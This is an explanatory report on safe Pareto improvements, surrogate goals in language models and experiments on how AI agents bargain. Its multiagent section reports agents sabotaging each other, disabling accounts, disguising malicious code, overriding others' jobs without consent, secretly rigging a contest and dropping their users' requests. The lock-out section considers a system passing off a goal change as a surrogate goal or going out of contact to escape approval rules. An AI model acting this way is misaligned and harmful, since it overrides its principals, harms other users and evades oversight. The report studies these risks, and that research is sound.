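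A token game of this kind can't help in the 100-unit dispute, though. If A and B can each lock in or stay flexible, three of the four outcomes already use all 100 units: 50/50, 60/40 and 40/60. In those outcomes neither party can gain unless the other loses, so the token game must leave them unchanged. If multiplying by a number and adding a constant leaves two different payoffs unchanged, it leaves every payoff unchanged, so the clash must still give each party 20. The simulated war avoids this limit because it doesn't preserve the original incentives. It relies on the parties to reveal honestly what they would have done without it, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld acknowledge is a strong assumption.

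In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) look for ways around the limit. If the players can pay each other, token games can help in many more disputes, but still not in this one. The players can also agree to burn some of their gains, which sometimes makes an SPI possible by keeping one player's payoffs fixed while the other's rise. But in a two-player game where a plain token game fails, burning can benefit only one of the players.

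The most powerful version brings in an outsider. Suppose A and B agree never to fight. If both lock in, they divide the units peacefully but keep only 20 each. The other 60, which a fight would have destroyed, go to an outsider who has paid for that right in advance. If the outsider expects each side to lock in one time in three, the chance that both do is one in nine and the right is worth about 6.7 units. A and B share the payment, so each gains about 3.3 units whatever happens. Their incentives don't change, because the payment is the same in every case and they still lose 60 units between them if both lock in.

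The outsider must have no influence over the negotiation, and A and B must not make other commitments before the sale that would raise the price. They also shouldn't learn the price until they have made their choices, since it would reveal how likely the outsider thinks a clash is. A third party can hold the money until then. If nobody wants to buy the right, two pairs of parties with separate disputes could swap their rights. These arrangements seem plausible for companies dividing money. It is harder to imagine who could buy such a right from two governments close to war, or make them pay.

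Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on random two-player games, with 50,000 games for each size from three to nine options per player. Token games with payments produced SPIs much more often than earlier methods, and with larger gains. But payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on one SPI, because gains could be shifted from one player to the other. The results help compare methods, but random payoffs are poor evidence of how often real disputes have an SPI.

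Finding an SPI can also be hard. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether one exists in their original setting is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. For token games with random draws, burning or payments, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, solves the problem efficiently.

### Better than what?

Oesterheld has pointed out a gap in the justification for surrogate goals and SPIs. An SPI may improve on a party's default strategy and still be worse than some other strategy the party could choose. In the advertising example, A does better with the surrogate goal than with its usual policy of giving in to 70 percent of threats. But it might do better still by never paying anyone, because B would then have no reason to make the threat.

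One way to close the gap, which DiGiovanni and colleagues try, is to find a change that helps a party whatever strategy it starts from. If A prefers never to pay, it can adopt that policy and add a surrogate goal. Most people will leave A alone, and if someone threatens it anyway and follows through, they may burn their own money instead of attacking the company. A can then use the SPI without giving up its preferred strategy.

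Oesterheld also discusses splitting the decision into two steps, which he calls decision factorization. A first decides whether to adopt a surrogate goal, and only later decides how to respond to threats. In the first step, A compares two futures that differ only in whether it has the surrogate goal, so the SPI argument applies. This works only if A adopts the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments. If a developer first locks its system into a fixed response to threats, it may be too late for a surrogate goal to help.

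## Surrogate goals in language models and the effort to keep SPIs possible

A surrogate goal works only if a system responds to threats against the goal in the same way as threats against what its principal cares about. In April 2026, researchers published the first experiment on whether language models can do this.

### The same threat in two versions

GPT-4 drafted 101 scenarios for the experiment, and people reviewed each one twice and corrected most of them. In one, a restaurant owner named David has refused to buy a listing from ScamCo, a fraudulent online directory. In the ordinary version, ScamCo threatens to spend a certain sum spreading damaging rumours about his business. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same sum of its own money. Each scenario also has a pointless version, in which the threatener would waste the money on something like baking pineapple pizzas.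 A model reads one version and decides whether the target should give in.

By default, some models tended never to give in to threats, and a model that ignores every threat treats both versions alike without needing a surrogate goal. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The researchers suspect that this habit comes from training text, where people rarely threaten to do something the target wouldn't mind. They told the models to always give in to highly effective threats and never to ineffective ones. This made the responses varied enough to compare, but the results don't show how the models would handle threats without these instructions.

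Let p be the chance that the original model gives in to the ordinary threat in a scenario, and q the chance that the modified model gives in to the surrogate threat. The researchers estimated the average of (q − p)² across the scenarios, where zero means a perfect match. They sampled only 20 answers for each threat, so the raw estimates are very noisy. Even if p and q are both 50 percent, the squared difference between two sets of 20 answers will average 0.025 by chance, which looks like a gap of about 16 percentage points. The researchers subtracted an estimate of this noise from their results. After the correction, a value of 0.001 corresponds to a typical gap of about 3 points.

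### Four methods

The simplest method is a single long prompt. It explains surrogate goals, tells the model to treat a threatener burning $1,000 exactly like a threatener spending $1,000 to harm the user, and lists examples of when this rule applies. The prompt doesn't include sample answers, because the right answer is a probability that depends on how often the model gives in to ordinary threats. If it gives in to an ordinary threat a quarter of the time, it should give in to the matching surrogate threat a quarter of the time, which no single example can demonstrate.

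Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on chosen examples, is better suited to teaching a probability. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 69 of the scenarios and tested it on the other 32. In one variant, they took the model's own answers to the ordinary threats and trained it to give the same answers to the surrogate threats. In the restaurant scenario, it would learn to answer a threat to burn money with reasoning about rumours. Two other variants used answers written by GPT-4. The researchers discarded some of these until the share that gave in to the threat was about the same as for GPT-3.5.

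The third method is a form of scaffolding, in which a program calls the model several times with different prompts. The model first checks whether someone is threatening to burn their own money. It then rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one that would cost the threatener the same amount, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. Finally, it decides how to respond to the rewritten threat, using its usual instructions.

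The fourth method uses the same three steps, but a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on 71 scenarios does the rewriting. Ordinary GPT-3.5 had refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

### How well the methods worked

Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, the three-step method did almost as well, and the single prompt did much worse. The ranking was the same across the models tested. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also barely changed responses to ordinary threats, while the single prompt changed them noticeably.

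A model with this surrogate goal might also protect money in situations that don't involve threats. For example, it could waste its principal's resources campaigning against an art installation in which someone burns banknotes. The researchers tested for this with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody makes a threat. In 266 of these, someone plans to burn the money, and in the other 950 it might burn by accident.

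| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Typical change in scenarios without threats |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, answer only | Poor | More than 10 points |
| Single prompt, with written reasoning | Poor | Slightly more than 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The 9-point figure is for fine-tuned models that also received the single prompt. The researchers thought a change of more than 10 points would be unacceptable in most circumstances.

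Results on standard benchmarks were similar. The researchers used 570 exam questions from MMLU, 350 competition problems from MATH and 164 programming tasks from HumanEval. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on the scores. The single prompt greatly lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores, mostly because the model refused to answer more often, but it didn't lower those of GPT-4, a similarly capable model. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, only the single prompt lowered scores, and only for a few models.

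The researchers also checked whether a surrogate goal changes a model's other attitudes, and found little or no effect. This is their weakest test. They sampled 100 statements for each of 22 personality traits, but the models refused to answer so often that only 197 of the 2,200 statements were usable. Those included 45 about deferring to experts, but only 11 about psychopathy and 2 about narcissism.

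### Why separate prompts help

In the three-step method, the model that makes the decision never receives the instructions about surrogate goals. When someone threatens to burn money, it receives the threat rewritten as an ordinary one, so it gives in with the right probability as long as the rewriting is accurate. If nobody threatens to burn money, it receives the original text, and its answer changes only if an earlier step has made a mistake. With the single prompt, the model's input includes a page of instructions about extortion even for unrelated tasks, such as solving an algebra problem.

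The match has to be very close. In the advertising example, a gap of 3 percentage points, which looks small on the researchers' scale, is enough to cause problems in either direction. B prefers threatening to burn $95 only because that threat is worth $1.50 more to it, on average, than the advertising threat. If A gives in to 67 percent of the burning threats instead of 70 percent, they are worth about $9 less, so B goes back to threatening the company. To win B over again, A would have to respond in the same way to a threat to burn only about $70. If A gives in 73 percent of the time, the burning threat is worth about $9 more, and B has more reason to make it.

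### What the experiment leaves open

The researchers did the fine-tuning in April 2024, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are all far behind current models. Newer models may follow the single prompt more precisely, but the difference between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus suggests that general capability doesn't guarantee this.

The scenarios are also simpler than most real disputes. Each involves one threatener and one target, who can only give in or refuse. A real company might respond to hostile advertising with a positive campaign of its own, and it isn't clear what the matching response to burning money would be. A real threat may also draw in a third party that a surrogate threat would not. For such cases, the researchers suggest instead measuring how much other agents manage to extract from the system with each kind of threat.

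The experiment also has no threatener who chooses between the two threats, so it can't show whether a threatener would switch to the harmless one. In the scenarios, both threats cost the threatener the same amount, which avoids Baumann's concern that the two sides may not know how attractive each threat is to the other.

A real threatener would also have to believe in the surrogate goal, and that may be hardest with the three-step method, which has the fewest side effects. Fine-tuning puts the surrogate goal in the model itself. In the three-step method, only the program around the model makes it act as if it minded burnt money, so B wouldn't find a surrogate goal even by inspecting the model perfectly. B would have to verify the whole arrangement and be sure that A's owner won't switch it off when a threat arrives. Remote attestation could help with this, but the experiment didn't include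 it.

### Why lock-out might matter

The experiment suggests that developers could build a rough surrogate goal into a system. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that early decisions could make such cooperative methods impossible or unattractive later, a problem it calls lock-out. Its April 2026 agenda is mainly about preventing lock-out of SPIs.

In its agenda, the Center concedes that advanced AI systems will probably use SPIs by default, because an SPI is in everyone's interest by definition and capable systems therefore have a reason to look for one. But the Center doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. AI systems, or the people directing them, might give up the option by mistake, and the systems may not learn to reason carefully about unfamiliar ways to bargain even as their other abilities improve. SPIs might also come too late, after a conflict has begun. The Center puts less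 weight on this concern because asking developers to keep an option open is less controversial than asking them to use it early.

The value of this work depends on how likely AI systems are to use SPIs without it. If they would use SPIs in 90 percent of the disputes where SPIs could prevent a disaster, research that halves the remaining share would add 5 percentage points. If they would do so in 99.9 percent, it would add only 0.05 points. The agenda gives no figure for this likelihood. It argues that the conflicts are so destructive that even a modest improvement is worth having, but this will mainly persuade readers who already expect such conflicts to be fairly common.

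### Losing the incentive

The agenda distinguishes two kinds of lock-out. In incentive lock-out, every party could still use an SPI, but at least one no longer wants to. For example, A's developer might lock A into a higher demand because it expects any war to be simulated rather than real. B then refuses to use the SPI, so as not to reward the higher demand, and the two fight a real war.

Timing could cause the same problem. DiGiovanni is still investigating whether parties have less reason to agree to an SPI when one of them commits first. If they do, a developer that puts off the question until a rival has committed may be too late to reach an agreement.

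He also hopes to find an easier way for A to reassure B than proving what A would have demanded in different circumstances. A's developer might give A a surrogate goal and then leave all the bargaining to A, so that B would only have to verify that A's goal had changed. A developer that settles A's demands first would rule out this approach, perhaps without knowing it existed.

### Losing the ability

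Implementation lock-out occurs when a system can no longer carry out an SPI even if everyone wants one. In the agenda's example, developers guard against misalignment by strictly forbidding their AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then kills everyone who could give approval, the surviving system can never adopt a surrogate goal. It might still face threats to create suffering on a huge scale, with no way to redirect them.

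The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests an exception for cases where the change is a surrogate goal and the system can't reach any humans. It expects this to add very little risk of misalignment. That may be too optimistic, because a misaligned system could describe an ordinary change of goals as a surrogate goal, or arrange to be out of contact. A rival that wanted the system to change its values could also cut it off from humans. Developers would need a precise definition of a surrogate goal and some way to enforce it when nobody is there to check.

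The rule also leaves several alternatives open. Humans could approve a surrogate goal long before any war. Neither a simulated war nor the three-step method from the April 2026 experiment requires either side to change its values, although a threatener may find the three-step method less convincing than a real change of goals. A reasonable rule can therefore remove one useful option, but a developer that had planned ahead would still have others.

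The Center wants to collect many such scenarios and turn them into a checklist of warning signs that people and AI systems could consult before making a commitment. It may abandon the checklist if most of the danger comes from commitment races, which are hard to influence, or if simply telling people and AI systems about SPIs would prevent most mistakes. In the latter case, developers might only need to include good explanations of SPIs in their training data. One researcher who responded to the agenda instead wanted a list of situations in which SPIs would help, which would make it easier to judge how much would be lost through each kind of lock-out.

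### Testing models for bad commitments

The Center plans to test current models for these mistakes. Some tests cover behavior, such as recommending a commitment that rules out SPIs, possibly because the user asked for one, or failing to suggest an SPI where it would clearly help. Others cover understanding. A model that has just read a definition might misjudge whether something is an SPI, misunderstand the other side's incentives, or treat a disputed point in the theory as settled. It might also make a high-stakes decision without looking into alternatives, despite having the time and tools to do so.

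For example, a tester could ask a model to advise a company that is about to irrevocably commit its negotiating agent to demanding 60 percent. A good adviser would ask what happens if the other side has done the same, and might suggest a less harmful fallback. A model that drafts the commitment without comment would fail the test.

But a model can have good reasons to reject an SPI, so the Center counts only unambiguous failures. It plans to start with conversations, then move to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents, and later to richer settings such as Welfare Diplomacy. It also wants to see whether simple measures, such as giving a model reading material about SPIs, improve the model's behaviour.

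This work is at an early stage. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, describes a workflow for the first tests, sets out next steps and gives his rough sense of which failures are clear enough to count. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the organisation is also building a benchmark of how well models understand and reason about SPIs, but its "very limited capacity" is holding the work back. The agenda reports an informal impression that current models mostly reason poorly about SPIs, even with plenty of background material. This doesn't show how often a model would make a harmful commitment.

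### The proposals to AI companies

The Center on Long-Term Risk's requests to AI companies have become more cautious. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) announced that the Center would turn its draft policies into "fully fleshed-out, concrete, practical asks" during 2026. At a February 2026 workshop where the Center discussed proposals, outside participants stressed that the concepts needed more work and that the Center should test models for unambiguously bad behaviour. The Center incorporated this advice into the April agenda.

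The Center's agenda includes a "pitch" to the technical staff who decide how companies train and deploy their models. It would explain SPIs, show examples of current models undermining them, and identify training goals or deployment commitments that might rule them out, with easy ways to avoid this. The Center also wants to include historical precedents and explain where they differ from SPIs. One precedent is counting coup, a practice among Native American peoples of the Great Plains in which a warrior could win honour by touching an enemy without killing him.

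For now, the Center isn't asking for expensive or far-reaching changes to training, which makes companies more likely to agree and limits the damage if the theory is wrong. But a company has little reason to make even an inexpensive change without evidence that its models make these mistakes, so the proposal depends heavily on the test results.

### Whether the tests will be informative

The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that clear failures may appear in only a small share of high-stakes bargaining prompts. A few striking examples could still alert a company to the problem, but measuring whether a remedy works would take far more data. If a model fails on 1 percent of prompts and a remedy halves that rate, testers would need roughly 4,700 prompts with the remedy and as many without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Software could easily generate that many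 prompts, but someone would still have to decide which failures were clear.

Findings about current models may also not apply to later ones. AI safety researchers often study today's models to prepare for more powerful systems, but some of the planned tests seem better suited to this than others. Models are likely to stop misunderstanding definitions as they improve. A tendency to draft whatever commitment a user asks for could last longer, because it may come from training models to be helpful rather than from a lack of ability. The Center still expects designing the tests to be useful practice. If the results are disappointing, it plans to work more on theory and on preparing AI systems to help with the research.

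Even a successful test could lead to a harmful remedy. If a company responds to the results by training its model to avoid irreversible commitments, the model might also hesitate to bind itself to honour the result of a simulated war, or put off adopting a surrogate goal until after it has made other commitments. In the 100-unit dispute, B might be ready to sign an agreement to simulate any conflict while A keeps asking for more time. If both lock in demands for 60 before A signs, A's caution will have led to a real war instead of a simulated one.

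The Center mentions the danger of delaying useful commitments, which is one reason the agenda focuses on narrow mistakes rather than a model's general style of bargaining. Training a model to be wary of all commitments could easily make it hesitate over useful ones, while teaching it to recognise an SPI correctly is unlikely to. But a company that receives a set of bad examples may find general wariness easier to teach.

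## Whether more capable AI agents bargain better

Experiments with language-model agents now provide some evidence on whether greater capability alone leads to agreement. More capable agents might reach more agreements or find terms worth more to both sides. Or they might only win a larger share for themselves, which would not help prevent conflict.

### Agents that share a budget

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people but draw on the same limited resource. Its 77 scenarios cover a shared computing budget, a fully booked clinic, a queue for software changes before a release, and group orders and bookings. The study compared a single coordinator serving everyone with teams in which each person had their own agent. It used up to five models in each setting: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra,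 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max. Each team consisted of copies of one model.

In the budget scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers want more computing than the budget allows, and some of their jobs matter more than others. The scores show how much of the greatest achievable value the agents produced:

| Model | One coordinator | Team that can exchange messages | Team that can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
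| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Opus 5, the stronger model, achieved a larger joint gain than Sonnet 5 in every arrangement. But its team of separate agents still scored 34 points below its coordinator, a larger gap than Sonnet 5's 20 points.

Much of that loss isn't bargaining failure in the strict sense. A coordinator that puts important jobs first may leave some researchers worse off than a team would. Many agents also did nothing, which is different from refusing a deal. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6-sol and from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes where this happened usually scored higher, so a high total score doesn't prove that the agents agreed on anything.

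Claude teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator once they were given a leader, an agent with no jobs of its own that was told to rank jobs by value and direct the others. Rival companies or governments may have no such leader, and Paliskara and colleagues warn against assuming that one will exist.

The group orders come closer to a commitment problem, in which two systems lock in demands before either can check what the other has done. In this harmless version, one person makes a special request, such as paying more than an even share of the lodging so that others pay less, and an agent can complete the booking before reading its messages. Someone had sent the request to the agent that made the booking in 94 to 99 percent of completed episodes, but the message had reached that agent's working context in only 47 to 67 percent.

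Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages helped a good deal. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 episodes with this rule, the agent honoured the request in 73 percent of them, compared with 46 percent when they reran the episodes unchanged. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62 and 30 percent. Developers could adopt a similar rule for bargaining commitments, though a rival that gains by committing first would have a reason to ignore it.

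### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares successive models in an open conflict. Three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use. It ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

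With every model tested, the agents soon treated each other's work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. In most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent locked out the others or the agents never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, a much stronger model, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce.

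That is a large improvement, and it fits the view that capable systems will find ways to cooperate. But the Mythos models often locked out their rivals first, then restored their access and negotiated. Unlike a missile strike, a lockout can be undone. Anthropic concludes that a model's willingness to cooperate is separate from its other capabilities, and that models better at carrying out tasks can also use force more quickly. Training and ability both change between generations, so the comparison can't show which one produced the truces.

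In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest and let the winner choose the program's language. Only one language could be used, so the contest served the same purpose as a lottery over an indivisible prize. The losers honoured the result. But the agent working in Rust had privately looked for measures that would seem neutral and still favour Rust. It was bargaining over the procedure itself, and the others accepted its terms rather than continue the conflict. They also gave up what their own users had asked for, and those users might not have approved.

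All three agents were copies of one model. Similarity can cause clashes, though it might also make agreement easier than it would be between rivals' systems. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate branches of a shared project the same name. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found that groups of nine identical agents choosing between services left capacity unused, and that giving the agents different inputs reduced the loss. Two copies considering whether to lock in a demand could fail for the same reason, since if committing looks worthwhile to one, it probably will to the other.

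### Buying and selling

The best evidence that stronger models reach more agreements comes from ordinary negotiation. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each one, a buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity and a total payment, taking turns making offers for up to ten rounds. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. If they failed to agree, both got nothing.

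In the main part of the experiment, each of nine models negotiated with a copy of itself. The weakest group was older models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-14B), and the strongest group was GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max.

| Models | Reached a deal | Share of possible joint gain | Share after the cost of delay | Deals that lost one side money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 96.8% | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
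| Middle | 99.9% | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Strongest | 100% | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |

The stronger models agreed more often and found better terms. They also took longer, averaging 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75 for the weakest. In theory, ideal bargainers would need 1.25. Once Liang and Xu accounted for the value lost to delay, the strongest models did no better than the weakest.

On average, the nine models missed 4.6 percent of the possible joint gain. Poor terms accounted for 2.9 percentage points of this, failed deals for 1.1, and loss-making contracts for the rest. The strongest models never failed to reach a deal.

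In 1,440 negotiations between GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max, which come from different developers, every pair reached a deal, and the pairings captured between 95 and 99 percent of the joint gain. This is the strongest evidence here against the worry that independently built systems will fail to agree. The result contrasts with that for the separately trained agents that Stastny and colleagues studied in 2021.

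One possible reason is that language models learn from much of the same human writing. In the experiment, all nine models divided the gain more evenly than theory predicted. Impatient buyers got 40 percent instead of about 13, and patient buyers got 71 percent instead of about 91. A shared habit like this can work as a bargaining norm without being negotiated. Systems that learn mainly by competing for rewards might lose this habit.

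The game also makes agreement easy. Any profitable deal beats no deal, neither side can bind itself to a demand, and both can revise their offers for ten rounds. Even 1,440 successes in a row are compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a failure rate as high as about 1 in 480. At that rate, 1,000 independent disputes would have an 88 percent chance of including at least one failure.

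### Better terms or a larger share

Stronger models sometimes gain only at their counterpart's expense. The weaker GPT-5-mini got 35 percent of the joint gain when it bought from GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 got 52 percent when they swapped roles. The joint gain was about the same as when each model negotiated with itself, so the extra capability mostly moved money from one side to the other. Liang and Xu cite a similar result from Anthropic's Project Deal, in which employees' agents traded real belongings and the more capable agents sold for more and bought for less.

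This pattern doesn't hold reliably across developers. Qwen3-Max, one of the strongest models in the experiment, kept only 27 percent of the gain when it sold to the other two. An agent's instructions mattered more than its capability. The patience assigned to each side explained 90 percent of the variation in shares that the design could account for, while capability explained 8 percent.

Many benchmarks don't distinguish between reaching a better deal for both sides and winning a larger share for one. For example, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between models' negotiating scores and their results on MMLU, a general knowledge test. But the negotiating score rewards buyers for pushing prices down and sellers for keeping them up, so the correlation is weak evidence about whether stronger models avoid bargaining failure.

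An agent can also reach deals often and still bargain poorly. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro reached a deal 99.9 percent of the time when one was possible, but it scored only 0.52 for the surplus it captured, compared with 0.69 for Claude Opus 4.6. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested whether agents respect their principals' limits and instructions. The 17 models represented their principals faithfully in 6 to 75 percent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 92 percent for a simple rule-based agent.

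*TERMS-Bench* also found that the accuracy of the leading models' estimates of their counterpart did not improve over ten rounds and sometimes got worse. Two agents can reach a deal without understanding each other if both would accept almost any terms, but when the bargaining range is narrow, that lack of understanding could lead to a fight.

AI agents have more room for improvement in more complicated markets. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested models on 160 tasks, including some with several buyers and sellers. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, achieved 54 percent of the maximum joint gain, with failed deals counted as zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved 43 percent and GPT-5.4 41 percent. These models did better than open-weight ones, so capability seems to help here as well. But the score combines failed deals with poor terms, so it's unclear how much of the shortfall comes from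 failure to agree.

### Simulated crises

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test bargaining behaviour in three existing environments. One of them, Project Kahn, has produced alarming results. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

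No model chose one of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 7 percent of choices. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance.

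GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the difference. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline because opponents learned that they could exploit its restraint. Payne didn't compare successive generations of models, so these results don't show whether a more capable model would have behaved better.

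It isn't clear that the models missed deals that both sides would have preferred. Every game produced a winner, so a player that wanted to win had little reason to compromise. The problem is easier to see in Ricci (2026), where 15 models from several developers played the war game *Age of LLM* 54 times. Players accepted only 1 of 14 peace offers and 3 of 46 ceasefires. But a win earned 3 points, while peace earned each side only 1. A player with an even chance of winning could expect 1.5 points from fighting on, so refusing peace made sense unless the player thought the chance of the war destroying both sides was more than one in three.

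Welfare Diplomacy, another environment on the Center's list, avoids this flaw. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) explains that players earn points each year for holding more supply centres than military units. The game has no single winner, so everyone can gain by disarming together. The third environment, MACHIAVELLI, is a set of text adventures that measure how often an agent uses unethical means to reach its goals. Each adventure has only one player, so it can show whether an agent is willing to deceive but not whether two agents can reach a deal.

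Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a simpler game in which mutual attack is worse for both sides than peace. In each period, two agents choose whether to attack, and any attack ends the game. Attacking alone is best, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack and being attacked while doing nothing. He ran 320 games with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, giving 80 games for each version:

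| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% |
| Three agents | 81% |
| Two agents that know the game has ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents that can exchange non-binding messages | 42.5% |

Most wars in the basic version began immediately. About half were one-sided attacks, which gave the attacker its best outcome. Only the other wars left both sides worse off than peace would have. Exchanging messages helped, even though agents could break any promise, but more than two in five games still ended in war. The version with a known end shows how good reasoning can make matters worse. In the tenth and final period, agents have no future peace to protect, so attacking is the better choice. An agent that foresees this has a reason to attack in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Better reasoning doesn't solve this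 unless the agents can also make binding commitments.

### What changes when agents can make contracts

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and found no general trend towards cooperation in newer models. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The rate fell from 50 to 1.5 percent across generations of OpenAI's small models and rose from 8 to 57 percent across generations of Google's Flash models. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time.

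A low cooperation rate didn't mean that a model demanded more in bargaining, though. When models from different developers played each other, their average demands were all between 32 and 51 percent of the prize. Demands in that range are usually compatible. But an even split is the obvious answer when two sides are alike, so moderate demands in such games don't show what the models would do if the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules gave different splits.

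Newer models look better when they can make enforceable agreements. Tewolde's experiments, described earlier, compared contracts, mediation, reputation and repeated play. The full results in Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, include two generations of OpenAI models. These are each model's own average payoffs against all six models in the experiment, on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates:

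| Arrangement | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-5.2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.13 | 0.14 |
| Repeated play | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Contracts | 0.45 | 0.83 |

Without a mechanism such as contracts or mediation, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and the other models exploited it. The newer models almost always defected. But GPT-5.2 gained far more than GPT-4o from contracts and mediation. Greater capability may therefore help agents cooperate mainly when they can make binding agreements.

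The ranking doesn't strictly follow capability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56 with contracts, below the much cheaper Qwen3-30B at 0.78, partly because Claude was sometimes too generous. The table also doesn't measure joint gain directly, because a model's own payoff can rise through better cooperation or through a larger share.

The experiment also made it easier for the agents to settle on one contract. Each agent proposed a contract, all of them voted, and the software broke ties at random. Tewolde and colleagues point out that it is still an equilibrium for every agent to reject the contract and defect. Two rival governments would have to agree on the voting procedure before they could use it.

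### An experiment on binding demands

None of these experiments lets agents from different developers lock in incompatible demands faster than those demands can be verified. The contracts in CoopEval need the other side's consent, and *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tested responses to threats but told the models when to give in. The stakes are also imaginary or small. The Center on Long-Term Risk says it is unclear how well evidence from current AI systems will apply to future ones, and this uncertainty is greatest for systems that can make commitments no present agent can make.

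A better test could use the case in which A can use all 100 units and B at most 50. Each agent could talk, make offers, or commit irrevocably to a demand, but its counterpart would learn of the commitment only several turns later. If the two demands were incompatible, each agent would end up worse off than if it had given in to the other's demand. The test would score each agent only on its own result, so that neither gained by hurting the other.

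The experimenters would then pair copies of the same model, models from different developers, and older models with newer ones, and vary the delay. Some pairs would be able to make conditional commitments, and a control group would have no way to lock in a demand. The experimenters should record separately how often demands clashed, how much joint gain the agents lost through poor terms, and which agent got the larger share.

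If clashes between different developers' models became rarer with each generation while the delay stayed the same, that would support the view that more capable agents are better at reaching agreement. If newer models locked in earlier because they better understood the advantage of moving first, that would support Kokotajlo's warning about commitment races. Detecting a fall in the clash rate from 2 to 1 percent would take roughly 2,300 negotiations per generation. Liang and Xu ran more than four times that many in total, so the cost shouldn't be prohibitive.

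High stakes are harder to reproduce, but researchers could have agents negotiate for real people and raise the sums from $1 to $1,000 to see whether the agents become more careful or only commit sooner. They could also train some agents separately on different bargaining rules before pairing them, to test whether agents that don't share the same habits still agree as easily as today's models do.

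## Who works on the problem and whether it is neglected

Testing whether AI agents lock in incompatible demands would take fairly few resources, but few organisations prioritise such questions. The Center on Long-Term Risk comes closest to treating catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems as its main subject. Larger groups study cooperation between AI agents in general, and people who disagree about whether the problem is neglected mostly disagree about how much of that research counts as work on it.

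### The Center on Long-Term Risk

Clifton stepped down as the Center's executive director in January 2025, and Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor took over as managing director and research director. Taylor left in August. Cook has run the organisation since then, with Niels Warncke leading its experiments.

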